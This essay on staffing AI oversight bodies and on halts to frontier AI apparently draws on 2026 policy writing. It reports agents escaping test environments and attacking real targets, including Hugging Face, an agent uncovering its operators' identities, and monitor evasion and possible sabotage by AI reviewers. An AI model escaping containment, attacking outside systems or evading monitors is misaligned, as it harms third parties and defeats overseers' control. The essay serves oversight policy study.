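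Statistical methods are much older than AI evaluation. AISI estimates the uncertainty in its time horizons by repeatedly resampling its own results, a technique Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It also puts little trust in results from its six longest tasks, because statisticians have long known that small samples are unreliable. New models raise new statistical problems, such as how to compare runs that used different amounts of computing, but someone trained in the old methods is well placed to work on them.

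Ideas about how harm could occur have also been fairly stable. In May 2024 AISI published tests of models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of their safeguards. It was still publishing work on biological and cyber risks in the autumn of 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as "threat-modelled", meaning its designers worked out in advance how an attacker might approach it. Security specialists were doing this for human attackers long before AI attackers became a concern.

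Evaluators have had to add new dangers to the list. In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether models carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Such additions make an evaluator's knowledge incomplete, which is a milder problem than making it wrong, because she can still use what she knew.

Incident records can remain useful after the model involved is retired. In the cyber test that went wrong in 2026, AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real targets. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It was ready to resume most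 of its evaluations by 1 October. None of these changes is specific to the model involved in the incident.

An agent had also surprised AISI's staff in April, when they put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a supposedly closed test environment. Despite countermeasures, OpenClaw identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Including the case of Zero Energy's faulty router, there were three cases in 2026 in which an agent got more out of a test environment than its designers had intended. An evaluator who remembers all three has good reason to check the next environment carefully, whichever model she is testing.

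Working relationships have also lasted. AISI and its US counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that December they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Both bodies have since changed their names, but they were still testing together in July 2026. The people who arrange this work need to know whom to ask and what each side can share. A new model would not make that knowledge useless, though a new policy in either country could suddenly do so.

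This record is very short. Inspect has been public for less than three years, while training a weapons designer takes five to ten. Nobody can yet point to an AI evaluation method that has lasted a whole career, apart from those borrowed from older fields.

### Lasting knowledge that is hard to hire

In the earlier example of a job that needs both lasting and short-lived knowledge, keeping staff was the better choice once lasting knowledge that is hard to hire for made up about 18% of the job. Well over 18% of an evaluator's knowledge probably lasts for years, but much of it is easy to hire for. Universities teach statistics, companies such as SpecterOps employ people who understand network attacks, and anyone can practise with Inspect.

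Most of the lasting knowledge that an institute would struggle to hire for comes from running evaluations. Someone who has read hundreds of records of agents at work may notice that an agent succeeded by cheating, or suspect that one failed because of bad settings rather than a weak model. AISI has tried to make some of this knowledge explicit with Transect, a tool released in October 2026 that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to investigate closely. If such tools work well, newcomers will need less of this experience.

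Nobody has estimated how large this part of the job is, and it may be more or less than 18%. Building a successor to Zero Energy gives some idea of what it involves. The team would have to choose a new level of difficulty, find the right settings for new models and allow for attacks that no earlier model had tried. It could reuse the network designs, the statistics and much of the software, and could hire people who understand all three. But the staff who worked on Zero Energy saw a small error in a router spoil part of a five-month project. That has probably made them better at looking for small errors in general, while successors who only read about it would mainly learn to check routers.

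## Staffing an oversight body whose subject keeps changing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) competes for evaluators with the companies whose models it tests. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a standing invitation to AI researchers and engineers. The top grade receives a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395. What looks like an older AISI advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, offered the same total, with a lower base of £68,770 and a larger allowance. AISI therefore seems to have raised base pay without raising its best-paid researchers' total pay.

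Frontier companies can pay several times as much, partly in shares, and may also try to buy a whole team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The price, roughly fifty times AISI's annual budget, would have covered technology as well as people.

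### Who joins, and who leaves

AISI has still managed to hire people with extensive inside knowledge of the companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. AISI offers recruits early access to several companies' models, the chance to publish, and freedom from pressure to ship products. It also gives staff five days a year and a stipend for learning.

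Civil service rules make some of this expertise hard to use. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, said that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff and that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can miss niche technical talent. AISI has tried "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster.

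Wallich also said that slow security clearance can keep experts who are new to Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. The clearance specified in the older advertisement requires at least two years' residence in the UK. A researcher who moved from California to join AISI could wait those two years while much of what she knew about the latest models went out of date.

AISI publishes its headcount and budget but no departure rate, and neither its US counterpart nor the European Union's AI Office appears to publish one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these bodies lose 5% of their experts a year or 25%.

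Changes among AISI's leaders are easier to follow. In December 2025 its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that he had joined only a few months before. Less than a year later, de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. Leung had become vice-chair in September and taken on a role advising the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leaders of public bodies often change for political reasons, so these moves are weak evidence about the institute's evaluators.

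The government also disbanded AISI's parent department in 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a new department would take 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also had unsettled leadership. Its first director left in February 2025, and in April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would take over. The European AI Office, which had about 125 staff in 2025, includes many lawyers and policy officials as well as technical specialists. It has hired specialists as contract agents, whom EU staff rules generally limit to six years at the Commission's headquarters. It also gets technical assistance from METR, so it relies partly on another organisation's expertise.

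### Learning inside the companies

An evaluator can't learn about an unreleased model from published research. She has to use it or talk to people who have, so access to current systems is part of her training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for granting outsiders access, since the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

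Some dangers also appear long before a model is finished. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become such an evaluator, but evaluators who see only finished models will learn little about how those models went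 wrong in training.

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what information falls into them.

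METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The people at METR who saw Anthropic's confidential evidence can learn from it, but evaluators at AISI or a university get only the conclusions. The evidence is explicit knowledge and may be easy to copy, but confidentiality gives it a drawback of tacit knowledge, because in practice only the people who have seen it can use it. If they leave METR, their successors may have to ask Anthropic for it again.

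OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
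- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

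*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, and its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

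Limits on talking with employees may hold back assessors' learning more than limits on data. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the company must be involved before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", which is much of what senior weapons designers did for junior ones.

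OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. For now the stays are short, and six weeks may be enough to learn how OpenAI tests its current models but not to see which of those tests still work on the next ones.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

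*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes full-time auditors inside AI companies and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors watch daily operations and check that the plant follows the rules.

Federal rules entitle resident inspectors to the same immediate access to the plant as its regular employees. The operator can't shorten their stay or choose who comes, and the commission can order an unsafe plant to shut down. METR and the assessors at OpenAI depend on agreements with the companies. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but those examiners, like the resident inspectors, have legal authority. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding and independence.

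Resident inspectors also have more time to learn. A plant runs for decades with much of the same equipment, so what an inspector learns in her first year is probably still useful in her fifth. But the commission limits her to about seven years at one plant so that she doesn't grow too close to the people she inspects. When she moves to another plant, the commission keeps her general skills and loses only some of her local knowledge.

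An AI oversight body could likewise employ evaluators for a long time but move them between companies. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare how they work. Confidentiality would limit this, since each company would want assurance that evaluators would not share its secrets with a competitor.

### Careers or fixed terms

Weapons laboratories try to keep designers for a career, because training one takes up to ten years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, deliberately rotates its programme managers instead. They usually serve three to five years and then return to universities, companies or other parts of government. The agency wants people with recent technical experience and new ideas, who know they have little time to carry out those ideas. It relies partly on longer-serving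 contractors to remember what earlier managers did.

Losing institutional memory does less harm at DARPA than at a safety body. DARPA's managers choose research projects, many of which the agency expects to fail. An AI evaluator who repeats a predecessor's mistake may miss a dangerous capability or let an AI agent attack a real company.

International inspection bodies are a closer comparison. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty generally limit professional staff to seven years. Even if everyone served the full term, about one in seven would leave each year. The same limit at a weapons laboratory would force many designers out before they had finished training.

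The chemical weapons body has at times kept or rehired inspectors beyond its tenure limit to protect expertise, and the test ban body can extend contracts to retain essential expertise or institutional memory. Neither seems to have published a measure of how much knowledge it has lost because of its limit, but the exceptions suggest that managers consider the loss serious, although their inspectors' subjects change more slowly than AI.

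The earlier formula roughly shows the trade-off for AI overseers. Suppose 5% of staff leave each year under a career system and 25% under four-year terms, and the learning rate is 0.3. The table keeps the earlier assumptions for lasting knowledge that recruits lack (d = 0, k0 = 0) and for fast-changing knowledge that they mostly have (d = 0.5, k0 = 0.8).

| How the body employs people | Lasting knowledge | Fast-changing knowledge | Average |
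|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a career post | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Everyone has a four-year term | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Career staff cover lasting knowledge, fixed-term staff cover the rest | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

If lasting and current knowledge matter equally, four-year terms for everyone are the worst choice, because the staff lose far more of the first than they gain of the second. A mixed workforce does best, but only slightly better than a career workforce, and even that advantage depends on dividing the work neatly. But the team that built Zero Energy needed people who understood current models and people who could spot a badly configured router, and they had to work on the same range.

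AISI could build a mixed workforce with its existing hiring methods, because it already takes some people on secondment (temporary loan from another employer). Career staff could look after incident records, test methods and relations with companies, and people on secondment could teach them about the newest models.

### What rotation costs

A body that rotates its experts has to keep finding new ones, and most people who have worked on unreleased frontier models work for the companies that make them. Overseers would then depend on the same few companies for both access and recruits. Some already rely on them for other resources. METR gets free use of models from several developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new UK biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).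 A company that disliked an overseer's findings could legally make the overseer's next assessment harder.

Rotation also sends people back to industry, which can make them reluctant to offend a future employer. In September 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the government about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The committee's chair called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what prevented him from sharing commercially valuable information. An evaluator who moved to a company would raise similar questions, though Clifford was not an evaluator himself.

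Friendships can create conflicts of interest even when nobody changes jobs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

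Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially, and OpenAI's terms cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules make evaluators more credible but leave fewer people to recruit. Someone who left a frontier company last month is likely to own its shares and have friends there. If an oversight body makes her wait a year before assessing her old employer, she will be more independent, but much of her knowledge of its models will be out of date.

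Rotation would also remove the people who remember why a rule exists. If everyone at AISI served a four-year term, nobody who worked through its 2026 cyber test incident would be there at the end of 2030. Their successors could read the incident report, but they might have seen four years of tests go smoothly. They would be under pressure to test each new model quickly, and might start to see the extra containment checks as a waste of time.

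Long careers don't guarantee that a regulator will act on what it knows. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a career agency, had warned operators about this kind of corrosion in 1988 and had resident inspectors at the plant. Its own review concluded that the regulator, the operator and the industry had failed to follow up on what they already knew from other plants.

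### Letting AI do some of the overseeing

If people can't keep up with new models, AI may be able to do some of the work. AISI lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt at a cyber range. That is about 75 million words, or roughly 5,000 hours of reading for a person. Much of it may be text the agent rereads, but even a hundredth of it would take more than a working week. Evaluators therefore search the records with tools such as AISI's Inspect Scout and Transect, or Transluce's Docent.

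Scher, whose paper is about enforcing limits on AI research, would go further and have an AI check all the code that high-risk companies write. It could report only apparent violations, so human inspectors would not have to see a company's secrets. But he points out that inspectors would need to know the right check happened every time. They would also need confidence that the AI was competent, could not be tricked, and was not sabotaging the inspection.

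These problems are harder when overseers depend on tools from the industry they oversee. The most capable tool for the job is likely to be a frontier model, and its developer may be the company under review. An overseer could reduce this conflict of interest by using a competitor's model, or by running an open-weight model on its own computers and accepting that it is some months behind the frontier. However, developers train their models in similar ways, so different models may fail to detect the same things.

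Overseers can test such tools without fully understanding them. METR has tried to get past the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents. Evaluators could likewise plant known violations in a set of records and count how many an AI reviewer finds. But someone has to think of realistic violations, and a reviewer that catches all of them may still miss a kind nobody thought to plant. The overseers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the reviewer or the agents under review became much more capable.

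AI tools could also take away the work evaluators learn from. A newcomer who reads only the passages a tool selects may never learn what it tends to miss. She would be much like the inexperienced designer using a code whom Gusterson's interviewee compared to a drunk driver. An institute could have newcomers read a random sample of records before seeing the tool's results. The newcomers would get practice, and senior colleagues could check the tool where its results differed from the newcomers' judgments.

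## What a halt to frontier AI would freeze, and what would keep moving

All these ways of staffing an oversight body assume that companies will keep releasing more capable models. If governments enforced a halt to that development, evaluators' knowledge might stay useful for decades, as warhead designers' knowledge does. How much of their subject would stop changing depends on what governments chose to limit.

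| What governments limit | What stays fixed | What overseers must still follow |
|---|---|---|
| The computation used to train a model | The size of the largest legal training run | Better methods, which get a stronger model out of a run of the same size |
| Computation and AI research | The size of the run and most of the methods | Hidden research, growing stocks of chips, new uses of old models |
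| Measured capability | The score of the best legal model | Whether the score is honest, which methods developers are holding back, and how many people can reach the ceiling |

### A compute cap on its own

A compute cap limits the computation a developer may use to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of enforcing a cap because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for many of that year's near-frontier models.

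But developers can also improve models without using more computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, cuts the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If this continued under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, after one year a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After five years, the same cap would permit a model that would originally have needed 3^5, or 243, times as much computation as the cap allows.

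Scher and his colleagues list two open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, with threefold progress each year, developers under the cap could match DeepSeek-R1 in about 15 months and gpt-oss-120B in about 18.

More recent models would take longer to match. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes rare loss curves, revealing three generations of powerful internal models"). Developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would need a little over four years to match a model trained with 10^26. Evaluators would have some relief during those years, because each new legal model would be weaker than models they had already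 studied. A cap of 10^26 would have given them almost no relief, because it would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### Would a cap slow research?

Researchers need computation to try out new methods, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress. To look for evidence of this, Barnett catalogued 36 training innovations used in two well-documented open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation and hardware that went into the experiments that introduced each one.

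About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The team that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, trained all its models on one machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation, because many of them did the same arithmetic more efficiently, and nobody had to train a large model to check that the answers matched.

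A cap on hardware would have ruled out the other half, including methods that are useful only at large scale. One of these, ZeRO, helps developers spread the training of a large model over many chips. Testing it took little computation but required hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that required significant computation, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If these trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap could hold back future research more than Barnett's historical figures suggest.

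Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method omits failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model, which makes caps look weaker than they are. But the researchers he studied had plenty of compute and little reason to economise. People working under a cap would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Barnett also helped write the agreement that Scher and his colleagues propose, which goes beyond a cap, so his conclusion supports his own policy.

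The cap would still become ineffective even if it slowed research greatly. If research went half as fast, so that the required computation fell threefold every two years instead of every year, that computation would fall by a factor of about 16 over five years instead of 243.

A compute cap would halt much less progress in AI than the 1992 nuclear test moratorium did in weapons design. Like the moratorium, a cap would ban one large, conspicuous activity and leave research legal. But warhead designers could not find out whether a radically new design worked without the banned explosions, whereas AI developers under a cap could still train a small model with a new method and see whether it was better.

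### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

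Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24, so the hardware limit would make a banned run very slow for anyone avoiding the inspectors. It would do much less to stop research, because eight H100s would have been enough for half of Barnett's innovations.

For that reason, the agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would look for it using interviews, whistleblowers and other means. Suppose these restrictions cut the effort going into such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

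The effect on the earlier example depends on how strongly progress responds to effort. If a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress, five years under the restrictions produce only half a year's normal progress, and the factor of 243 becomes 3^0.5, or about 1.7. But research may have diminishing returns, in which case progress would fall by a smaller proportion than effort. The table also includes a case where the pace follows the square root of effort, so a tenth of the effort produces about a third of the progress.

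| Research effort that remains | Five-year factor if the pace is proportional to effort | Five-year factor if the pace follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 243 | 243 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.7 |

Even the worst restricted case is far below 243. But with a factor of 5.7, a developer obeying the 10^24 limit could just match gpt-oss-120B after five years, so evaluators could not assume that the best legal new models would stop improving.

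The 1 to 10% range is an assumption, since nobody has tried such a regime. The remaining effort might also be unusually productive if the people who broke the rules were among the most capable or had government backing. AI models can already do some AI research, so removing most of the human researchers would not necessarily remove most of the effort. Scher and his colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can fully automate AI research. They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that further advances could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

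Overseers would have to know a good deal about the research they were suppressing. An inspector who reads a laboratory's code has to tell a forbidden improvement from ordinary engineering, and Scher and his colleagues expect that the list of forbidden subjects might eventually have to grow. The inspector's knowledge of methods would change slowly, because few people would be allowed to develop new ones. But somebody would have to keep anticipating what a secret laboratory might try next, with few published results to learn from.

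### A ceiling on measured capability

The newest proposals would limit the results of training rather than its inputs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

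As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting text is behind most advances in AI, whatever the product built on top. A language model gives a probability to each token, or fragment of text, that might come next. To get its log-perplexity, developers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these over a test text and change the sign:

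log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear when models score between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

Models could pass through that range quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's published scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the old pace, OpenAI would have taken eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace, it would take about seven weeks, less time than the British institute needed to design a single cyber range.

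Pachocki wants developers to stay within a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Better oversight would therefore end the halt. The moratorium on nuclear testing that weapons designers have worked under since 1992 has no such milestone, and better simulations have generally given governments a reason to continue it.

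Altman and Brockman left most of the details open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not name the first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. But one company's pause is easier to start and to end than a limit that binds every company.

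### Why the yardstick matters

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

The most important problem with a limit on perplexity is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It ignores the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports two examples from Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining score, but on a combined measure of capability GPT-4o got 127 and o1 got 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than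 o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. If governments had frozen perplexity at about GPT-4's level in 2023, evaluators would still have had to learn about reasoning models, agents and most of the other developments of the next three years. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the comparison, though probably not enough to hide a large improvement in pretraining.

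Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its perplexity looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to read a company's data and training code to find subtler ones. They might also have to retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

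Even honestly reported scores can mislead when companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a word, and the logarithms add up to 1.4 for the whole word. A model that splits the word into two tokens scores 0.7 per token, while one that splits it into four scores 0.35 and wrongly looks far more advanced. Larsen and his colleagues think a third party could solve most of the comparison problem with a shared test set. The third party would also have to measure the score per word or per character.

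Kaplan's last objection is that if pretraining were capped, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. A perplexity limit could therefore give overseers more misbehaviour to study even while perplexity, the official measure of progress, stopped improving.

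He would also track three other things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A ceiling on overall capability would come much closer to freezing what evaluators most need to know. Their tests would last longer, because no legal model could become too capable for them. But companies that now want high scores would have a reason to want low ones, so the evaluators' main job would become getting models to show their full ability. Different settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games, so an evaluator could badly underestimate a model even when nobody was trying to deceive her.

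A ceiling also leaves developers free to find better methods and save them for later. Larsen and his colleagues call this build-up an overhang. A company could use several years of stored improvements at once if it broke the rules or governments relaxed them, and thieves might use them sooner. The three writers still favour a perplexity limit because they value the delay itself and think governments could lift the limit gradually, but they would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress too.

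Better methods would also let more people build models at the ceiling. If such a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the compute needed falls to a third each year, it would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. A developer could then train it within the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and his colleagues propose for banning dangerous runs. The most capable legal model would be no more dangerous than before, but overseers would have to watch many more copies of it and many more developers building it.

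Some proposals would only slow development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would give evaluators more time to learn about each model, but their knowledge would still go out of date.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

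Chip factories might keep running while frontier AI development was halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this would affect an agreement between two rival countries, one of which starts six months behind the other.

The lagging country advances by doing its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. The pace of its research depends on its computing power and on how much its existing AI helps. The borrowed ideas close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, and at the start they account for 81% of its progress.

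If the leader stops and the follower keeps going, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to borrow from the leader as the gap narrows. By comparison, Scher and his colleagues guess that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

Now suppose that both countries pause, and the follower later starts a secret project. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, and that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power. After 24 months, the follower has 16 times the computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. The flow of borrowed ideas does not speed up as much, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls only by about half, from 12 months to 5.74.

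The capability gap is the same as on the first day of the pause, but the leader has much less time to discover the project and respond. The countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, that happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

This date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could keep cooperating until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they could not cooperate at all. Joint safety research that each side could verify would extend the original date to month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the outset, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, a proposal for the United States and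 China to pause from 2035 to 2040. None of these changes alone would make an agreement last those 60 months.

Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Several of the numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Lifland work. His figures for how much each country values cooperation are assumptions, as is the fixed 12 months that the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated. His more general point needs fewer assumptions. If a country can secretly use a growing stock of chips, the same amount of inspection protects its rival less each year.

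In the model, if governments limited the number of new chips as well as their use, growth in the chip supply would no longer shorten the catch-up time. The agreement proposed by Scher and his colleagues would track new chips and inspect large groups of them, which makes secret use harder but still leaves inspectors with more to inspect. Better methods would shorten the catch-up time further, so Gan's result is another argument for restricting research.

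Ageing parts gave warhead custodians new problems after 1992, but those problems arose inside weapons the custodians held themselves. The people verifying an AI halt would instead have to track chips in other countries, and their job would get harder even if nobody cheated.

### Models already in use

None of these proposals requires companies to switch off their existing models. Scher and his colleagues explicitly want people to keep using current AI, and their inspectors would try to tell whether chips were running an old model or training a new one.

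People would keep finding out what existing models could do. OpenAI's engineers, for example, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score without retraining it. Users could also connect a model to new tools, run thousands of copies together or find new ways around its safeguards. More chips would make all of this cheaper. Test results from the day the halt began might therefore be wrong two years later, even though nobody had changed the model.

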